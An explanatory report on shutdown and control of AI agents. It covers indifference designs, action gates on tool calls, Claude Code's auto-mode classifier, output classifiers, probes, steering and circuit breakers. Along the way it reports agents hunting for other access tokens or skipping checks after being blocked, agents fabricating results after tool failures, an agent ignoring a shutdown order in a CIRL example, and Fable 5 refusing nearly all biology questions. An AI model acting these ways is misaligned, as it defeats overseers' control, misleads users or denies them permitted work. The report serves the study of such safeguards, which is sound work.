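The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing agents to have no preference about when they shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something else they value to do so. His design drops one of these conditions, that the agent can rank any two outcomes.

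*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the resulting rule Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The agent prefers one trajectory to another only if both have the same length. For example, it prefers collecting three coins in ten steps to collecting two in ten steps, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting five coins in twenty steps.

This rule alone doesn't determine whether the record-converting agent should save its work. Saving is better if the run is cut short, but otherwise finishing at once is better. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) adds conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. If the agent gave the short and long runs equal weight, saving would be worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 and finishing (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so it would save. As with causal indifference,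 disabling the button wouldn't change the weights.

Thornley and colleagues reported early tests on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), and Cullen and colleagues trained agents with deep reinforcement learning in 2026. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The training method reduces the reward for coins when the agent keeps choosing games of the same length. In a simplified version, each game is worth 1 at first, and the reward for a given length halves each time the agent chooses it. Over four games, an agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, while one that alternates between long and short earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

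Cullen and colleagues measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

An agent can score as perfectly neutral and fully useful while still delaying the end of the game half the time. For example, if the best possible result is one coin in a short game and three in a long one, such an agent averages two coins. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths won't accept even a small loss to change its chance of a shutdown, and outside a grid world, resisting a shutdown usually involves some loss. Grid worlds can't show whether the lack of preference would carry over to a more capable agent with a real off switch.

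### What a plain action gate does without

All these designs rely on some part of the agent being correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that part is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour.

In Carey's example, the system can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system calculates +54 instead of −50. It then believes that the risky plan is worth at least 2 whatever the person prefers. It can learn about those preferences from a shutdown order, but nothing it could learn would make stopping look better, so it ignores the order. The resulting loss of 50 in 5% of cases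 contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average can't be positive however the person responds.

Carey then replaces the system's judgement with a hard-coded stop that always works. The person asks for the safe plan and shuts the system down if it starts the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The stop is effectively an action gate, and it works even if the system is wrong about what the person wants.

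A hard-coded stop fails if the system can get round it. Carey's faulty system takes the hard-coded stop into account, so it follows any route to the risky plan that avoids the stop, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down removes this motive but also makes the system shut down when it is working properly. A simple form of indifference gives the system, when the button is pressed, the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if bypassing the button slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if bypassing it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the system can use the button's hardware for something else.

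A plain gate therefore requires less than these designs, but it gives the agent no reason to leave the gate alone. Indifference can provide that reason, but only if engineers can edit the reward, the agent chooses actions to maximise it, and there is an accurate estimate of the reward the agent would have received without the stop. A language model may be trained with rewards, but the finished model doesn't normally calculate a total reward before writing the next word, so there is no obvious place to add the correction.

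The off-switch design needs a sound model of what people might want and how often they make mistakes, and it needs people who know enough to decide well. Thornley's design needs a special form of training whose effects last in new situations. A gate needs none of this, and its designer can test it without knowing what the agent believes. But the designer has to find every route around the gate, and a capable agent may find one before the designer does.

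## Blocking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model only requests actions, and a conventional program carries them out, so developers can put an action gate between the model and its tools without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. But after the gate blocks a request, the program has to give the model some reply, which the model then uses as evidence in choosing its next step.

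### From generated text to a running command

The program around the model, often called a harness, assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The context contains the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a database command and the address of the server that should run it. The harness reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task.

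The gate checks each call after the harness has read it and before the tool runs. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that receives the agent's plan and the proposed call, and can pass the call, block it or send back a correction. The agent may revise the call a limited number of times. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the whole history. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a similar loop for agents that operate a computer through its interface. Because the blocked action never ran, the agent tries again from the same state as before.

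A harmless-looking command can start a script that does something else, and a gate that reads only the command may miss it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead checks the requests that running programs make to the operating system, such as a request to delete a file, and uses a language model to judge whether each one fits the task. In tests, coding agents ran the attackers' code in 335 of 340 attacks, but only 36 attacks succeeded. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks with the gate (72.94%) as without it (71.47%). The gate's weak point was the judging model, which was more likely to allow a harmful request if the agent's instructions had presented it as part of the job.

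The delivery robot had a camera and wheel encoders, but a language model's evidence about its current task is mostly its context. The model can check the state of a database only by making another tool call, and the result comes back through the same harness. The harness normally has to return some result after each call, and even an empty result is evidence, so a gate can't avoid affecting the model's evidence.

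### A deletion on the wrong server

Suppose a developer asks an agent to refresh a test database by deleting its customer table and importing a file of 500 invented customers. The import creates the table if it is missing and otherwise adds to it. But a configuration file has the wrong address and connects the agent to the production database, which holds the company's real customer records. The agent believes it is working on the test database and issues a call to delete the table. The gate has a rule against deleting production tables and blocks the call. The harness could respond in at least five ways.

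| Response | What the model can infer | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| An empty result | The deletion probably worked, because many commands return nothing when they succeed | Import the invented customers |
| "Table deleted" | The deletion worked | Import the invented customers and report success |
| "Error: operation failed" | The connection dropped, the table was locked, or a permission was missing | Retry, or try another command or password |
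| "Blocked: this is the production database. Nothing was deleted." | The address is wrong and the table is intact | Look for the test database, or ask the developer |
| A pause while a person decides | Nothing until the person answers | Depends on the answer |

If the gate returns an empty result or a false success, it saves the table, but the agent then damages it by adding 500 invented customers to the real ones. The gate has no rule against adding rows because the company's own software does that all day. The agent also includes the false success in its report, so the developer believes the test database is ready. Riedl and Harrison's robot had the same problem when its software recorded work that it had done only in a simulation.

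An empty result can mislead even an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose 90% of attempts to delete a table succeed, and an empty result follows 80% of the successful attempts but only 20% of the failures. By Bayes' rule, an empty result multiplies the odds of success by four, from 9:1 to 36:1, so the agent should be about 97% confident that the table is gone.

A generic error prevents that mistake, but it doesn't identify the cause. Retrying makes sense if the connection dropped, but an agent that lacks permission shouldn't look for another password. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a case in which the company's coding agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with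 an option that skipped the check.

The truthful denial corrects the mistake that made the block necessary. The delivery robot had to guess why somebody had refused its crossing, and it wrongly concluded that the bridge was less safe. The database agent receives the reason, so its best next step is to find the right address. But if the gate mistook a test server for a production server, its denial would give the agent a false belief, and the agent might give up on a harmless task.

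The model doesn't run during a pause, so an hour of waiting adds nothing to its context unless the harness records the time. The person may be able to edit a call as well as approve or reject it, as with the LangChain software that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Here, the person could correct the address and let the deletion go ahead on the test server. The harness would then have to put the edited call in the context. Otherwise the context would still show the production address, and the model would probably send the import there.

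### When nothing in the context signals a failure

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed. The agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure, and when it was, the agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence about failures to the prompt reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. These tools had broken down rather than been blocked by a gate, but a gate that returns an empty result gives the model just as little information about what happened.

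*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces the problem to agents that accept bad data the first time they see it. When a fault persisted, agents that retried the failing call at most once made up an answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried three times or more. This doesn't show that retrying prevents made-up answers, since an agent probably retries because it has already noticed the fault. Explicit permission denials reduced made-up answers but didn't eliminate them. Agents made up answers in 11% to 15% of these cases however often they retried, which the paper attributes to permission errors being impossible to mistake for real data.

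Models also differ in how they respond to a tool's refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer. With an ordinary tool, which returned irrelevant passages, two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4% of the time. When the tool returned a refusal instead, they declined 83.7% of the time. An instruction in the prompt raised the rate only to 32.3%.

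The order reversed for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The tool's refusal raised their rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. A possible explanation is that developers train newer models to distrust instructions in tool results, because attackers often plant them there. A denial message that works on one model may have almost no effect on another, so a gate has to keep blocking the action whether or not the model accepts the message.

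### Rules that a program can prove

The most predictable gates apply fixed rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule might let an agent delete a table only if it has already made a backup in the same session. The system is built on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and its developers proved that the gate's decisions always follow from the formal rules. When the gate denies a call, it reports which requirement the call failed to meet.

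On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the gate blocked every call that the formal policy forbade. Giving agents the reasons for its denials did not significantly change their success at the tasks, but they corrected blocked calls more often than after a denial without reasons. The developers also had Lean compute a corrected call and prove that it was allowed, without consulting the model. So far they have tried this only on recorded denials, so its effect on a working agent is unknown.

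The proof covers only the step from the formal rule to the decision. Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and the developers translated only the parts that a check on tool calls could enforce. They drafted the translation with a language model and corrected it by hand, and the proofs wouldn't reveal an omitted rule. The gate also depends on accurate inputs. If it looked up the server in the same faulty configuration file as the database agent, it would classify the production server as a test server and allow the deletion, and the proof would still be valid. The cart's monitor failed in the same way when it shared a faulty distance sensor with the controller it was checking.

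Fixed rules also miss whatever they don't inspect. In a small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), one policy blocked all six prohibited actions and allowed all 14 legitimate ones, but it let through both cases in its blind spot. A gate on tool calls can't block harmful text in the agent's reply, which needs a separate filter.

### Claude Code's permission system

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. People soon stopped reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Users pay more attention when judging something larger, and they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

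In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with an automatic check called auto mode. Auto mode immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. The database agent's deletion would also go to the classifier.

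The classifier works in two stages to limit the delay. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. It runs the second stage, where it reasons about the case at length, only if the first flags the action. Both stages use almost the same text, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. Anthropic does not report the delay in seconds.

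More than twenty default rules describe what the classifier should block, including irreversible deletions, turning off logging, running code from untrusted sources and changing shared systems without review. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default trusts only the current working directory and the remote copies configured for the project. A company has to list its other systems before the classifier will trust them.

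The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving something. It removed the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

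When an agent passes part of its work to a subagent, the classifier also compares the agent's instructions with what the user asked for. To the subagent, those instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them appears to be authorised.

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
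|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

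An outside test found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's secondhand summary of the test, reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions in tasks that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Even among the kinds of action that go to the classifier, it missed 70.3%. The tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest where the limits of the user's permission are unclear.

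Careless human review is a low standard for comparison. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. But in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). Users chose their own mode in those sessions, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

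A test against planted instructions provides less evidence about the gate, because almost all the attacks failed even without it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against the same models running without it.

Giving the classifier more facts seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by telling the classifier more about the project, such as whether its code was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also receives a list of the changes that would be lost.

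Claude Code also has fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests. A company could use such a rule to protect its production tables without relying on the classifier's judgement of what the user meant.

### What agents do after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the tool's result, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. Letting the agent continue after a single denial makes false blocks tolerable. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls will have about two blocked by mistake, and few long tasks would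 finish if each mistake ended the session.

Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The gate blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. An agent blocked from one route may then try a worse one, as the delivery robot might have tried the ford, so the gate has to check the alternative as carefully as the original.

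*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined what agents did after a gate called AttriGuard blocked one of their actions. When the gate correctly blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to complete the authorised one in 12 of 13 runs. When the gate blocked an authorised action by mistake, the agent failed to complete it in all nine runs. These are small numbers, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that obeys a mistaken block can't take the authorised action, whereas a correct block leaves that action available.

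Other results fit this explanation. In the pilot experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, agents finished their legitimate task in every attack that the gate interrupted, but those tasks never required the blocked actions. In 55 of the 300 guarded runs in *AgentGuard* (2026), the intervention led a coding agent to leave undone harmless work that it could have completed. The researchers consider this the main remaining problem.

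A gate can reduce that loss by offering a safe alternative. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks where an agent's data comes from and where it goes. When a call breaks a policy, the agent receives feedback, written for that policy and situation, that directs it towards a permitted action. On a set of tasks called AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. A plausible reason is that attacks also distract the agent from its work, and the feedback brings it back. However, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from offering an alternative, because there is no comparison with blocking alone.

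Blocking an agent when it fails a check may work better than only advising it. *EviACT* (2026) tested two versions of an agent that repaired faulty programs, using the same checks for both, such as whether the repaired program would build. In one version, a failed check blocked the agent from moving on. In the other, the agent saw the results but could ignore them. The agent solved 81.0% of 300 problems when the checks were enforced and 72.7% when they were advisory. The checks concerned quality rather than safety, but the comparison separates the effect of the block from the effect of the information, which most tests of gates don't do.

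Explaining why a tool call was blocked can also help an attacker. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to send the money to a different account, and the gate blocks the payment. If the gate gives no reason, the agent abandons the legitimate rent increase as well. If it explains what evidence a new account would need, an attacker who can read the message learns what to forge. *FORK* recommends a message saying that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker learns nothing useful.

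Rules for such messages are difficult to write by hand. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a silent gate and 39.3% against one that followed handwritten rules about what to disclose. Man and colleagues instead developed the gate's instructions by repeatedly testing them against an attacker that read every message. Attacks then succeeded 31.1% of the time, about as often as with the silent gate, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks.

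The same caution applies when there is no attacker. If the denial to the database agent said that deletions need an approval number, an agent intent on finishing its task might make one up. Telling the agent instead that the address belongs to the production server avoids this risk, because the agent doesn't learn of a requirement it could fake.

### Halting an agent through what it reads

All these gates require access to the agent's harness. The owner of a website that a malicious agent visits has no such access and can change only what the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, introduce KillBench, which tests whether text on a web page can make an agent stop partway through a harmful task. Such text changes the agent's evidence rather than blocking its tool calls, so it works only if the model responds by stopping.

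The method fails if the agent never receives the text, or if it reads the text and carries on. Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that got far enough received the text, so their results are an upper limit on how well the method would work in practice. Even so, whether an agent halted depended partly on chance and strongly on the model. None of the texts they tried stopped only malicious agents. They also disrupted agents doing harmless tasks on the same sites, much as the false satellite signals affected every ship in range as well as the drones.

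This method also conflicts with ordinary security. Attackers use text on web pages to redirect honest agents, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore instructions they find there. A model that learned this well would probably ignore an instruction to halt too.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* notes that some models have acted against stop mechanisms in tests. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system the agent runs on. They also recommend a range of responses short of a full shutdown. For example, IBM's AGENTSAFE framework first slows down an agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases.

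### Resuming after a stop

When a gate blocks a call before it runs, the harness can truthfully report that nothing happened. Recovering from a stop in the middle of an operation is harder. Suppose the agent has found the right test database and is importing the 500 invented customers when an operator cuts its connection after 300 rows. The agent receives only an error. If it assumes that nothing was imported and starts again, the table will contain 800 rows, 300 of them duplicates.

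In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a small program around the tool checks before every retry whether the intended result already exists, and lets the agent repeat the action only if it doesn't. This improved reliability without changing the model. In the import example, the check would have to count the rows rather than just confirm that the table exists, because the table exists once the first row is imported.

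Another safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. It works only if the agent sends the same key when it retries. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one, and varied only the extra key's description. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A developer could avoid the risk by having the harness attach the key, so the model doesn't have to choose.

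An agent also needs an accurate record of finished work before it can resume. *MobileGrail* (2026), a gate for agents that operate phones, keeps a list of completed effects as part of its context. It adds an effect only after it has allowed the action and the effect has been confirmed, so blocked actions and uncertain results never enter the list. Without this rule, an agent could resume from a plan it had written down but never carried out.

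Even an accurate record can go out of date. Suppose the database agent waits 40 minutes for a person to approve a deletion on the test server, and a colleague meanwhile loads new data into that table. The agent's context and the approved request still describe the old table. The harness should check the table again just before the deletion and ask for a new approval if it has changed. A robot arm has the same problem if a worker moves the drilling fixture while the arm is stopped.

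Sometimes an operator also needs to undo what the agent did before the stop. Bengio and colleagues assign this task to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. They cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can undo as a unit. Sent emails and completed payments are harder to undo this way than changes to rows in a table.

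Undoing an action creates a new mismatch between the context and the world. If an operator removes the 300 imported customers but the context still records the import, the resumed agent may start at customer 301 and leave the table with only 200 rows. The harness has to record the reversal in the context so that the agent starts the import from the beginning.

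## Stopping a model's output or changing its internal state

If a user asks a language model how to make a nerve agent and the model answers, the harm is in the text itself, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check. One way to stop the answer is to have a separate classifier read it as the model writes and cut it off. This leaves the model unchanged, just as a module in Brooks's robot was unchanged when another layer inhibited its output. The other way is to change the model's internal state so that it doesn't produce the answer.

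### A classifier that cuts off the reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers. Researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies of both kinds. The researchers paraphrase and translate these for variety and add machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards. They then train one classifier on the requests and another on the replies.

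The second classifier has to decide before the reply is complete. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each one the classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + the sum over all tokens of (error in the harm estimate after that token)

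The first term keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of this term. The second term rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful reply early.

The system can't undo a stop. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply ends at the second token despite the later 0.2. During training, the researchers therefore gradually switch to judging the classifier on its highest estimate so far.

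A low threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. In tests of a strict prototype, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their submissions answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

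A later version had new thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it used 23.7% more computing power. People who adapt to a classifier may do better than machine-generated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

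The cut-off can also fail when the classifier is right. One tester of a prototype seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the apparent success was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

### What the user and the next model receive

When a classifier stops a Claude model, the program that called the model receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The classifier can stop the model before the first word or partway through the reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text.

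In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model often answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user gets a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses so they can edit the message. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a stop.

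The stopped model receives no message and doesn't run again for that reply, so the stop can't change anything inside it. The next model sees only what remains in the conversation. If the reply was appearing word by word, the replacement model receives the text so far and continues from it. Otherwise it starts the reply from the beginning. When no replacement takes over, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn, because the classifier will otherwise keep refusing. Once they remove it, nothing in the conversation shows that a stop occurred. The database agent needed a truthful denial to find its mistake, but here the user has been told about the stop and usually decides what to do next.

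Because the classifier is separate, engineers can change what it blocks without retraining the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. The article also reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, including those from legitimate researchers.

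### Probes that read activations

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe doesn't change the activations, so it can't affect the model's knowledge or the quality of its answers, and its only possible side effect is stopping an output unnecessarily.

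In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole reply classified as harmful. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A harmful reply may begin with a harmless paragraph, and with this weighting the probe isn't penalized for giving that paragraph a low score.

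The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also adds very little computation, because it uses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

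Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic's newer system uses both. The probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's strong score for "harmless" outweighs the probe's weaker score for "harmful". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of two-stage check to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which the first layer used little computation to reject most of the candidates.

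In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computation needed for a larger model, Claude Opus 4. The company describes this as an 87% drop from the original refusal rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for a version of the older two-classifier design, so most of the drop probably came from changes other than the probe.

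The gain in protection is also less certain than it looks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak.

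Anthropic also has the model check for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each reply asking Claude to judge the conversation. On Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The judgement comes after the reply, so it helps Anthropic find misuse but doesn't stop that reply.

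### Steering the model while it runs

Activation steering changes the activations instead of reading them. At one or more layers, the software adds a fixed list of numbers:

h′ = h + kv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is a direction that researchers have linked to a behaviour such as refusing, and k sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the software stops adding v. The shutdown experiment on a small Qwen model used this method.

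Steering can unintentionally affect other abilities. Suppose later layers read "refuse" along the direction (1, 0) and "this compound is toxic" along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 × (1, 0) raises the refusal reading by 2 and the toxicity reading by 1.2, regardless of the compound. Only readings along directions at right angles to the added vector stay the same, and a network with many thousands of overlapping features may have few of those.

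Anthropic planned to use steering in a released product. According to the system card for Fable 5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The model would still answer, and the user wouldn't be told about the change. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure measures how often the company would intervene, not how much worse the answers would be or whether they would contain false statements.

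After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to a weaker model. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to release than a visible one, which has to be robust because people can probe it. Anthropic then revised the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the others.

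A visible refusal doesn't change what users believe about their own work. But an engineer who receives a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that a good design doesn't work, and drop it. Secretly weakening the answer prevents an action by giving bad evidence, as the forged reading at the bridge did, but it misleads the person instead of the machine.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models to permanently change the activations that would lead to harmful text. The model then produces a refusal or nonsense instead. The method needs two sets of examples, one of harmful replies and one of ordinary conversations. If the model already refuses some requests, the ordinary set also includes refusals so that the model keeps that ability.

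The loss compares the activations of the original model, h, with those of the retrained one, h′, on the same text:

rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss (ordinary text) = the distance between h and h′

total loss = c₁ × rerouting loss + c₂ × retain loss

The cosine, written cos, measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose h is (3, 4) for a harmful sentence. If h′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the rerouting loss is high and training keeps changing h′. If h′ is (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0, so the rerouting stops. Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0, making the activations opposite would not reduce it further. If h is also (3, 4) for an ordinary sentence, h′ should stay there, and a drift to (3, 4.5) would give a loss of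 0.5.

At the start of training, c₁ has its full value and c₂ is 0. By the end, c₁ has fallen by half and c₂ has risen to equal it, so training first disrupts the harmful activations and then increasingly preserves the ordinary ones.

The average share of harmful requests that succeeded across ten test settings fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. General ability barely changed. Llama's score on a conversation test went from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3. Protection was strongest against the kinds of harm that the training examples covered, and training on a narrow kind, such as cybercrime, carried over less well to others.

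Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes that halted the same models. They set the probes to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the circuit breakers did. The attack figures are averages over five settings.

| | Llama: ordinary requests refused | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Mistral: ordinary requests refused | Mistral: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2% | 32.6% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
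| Linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Small neural-network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
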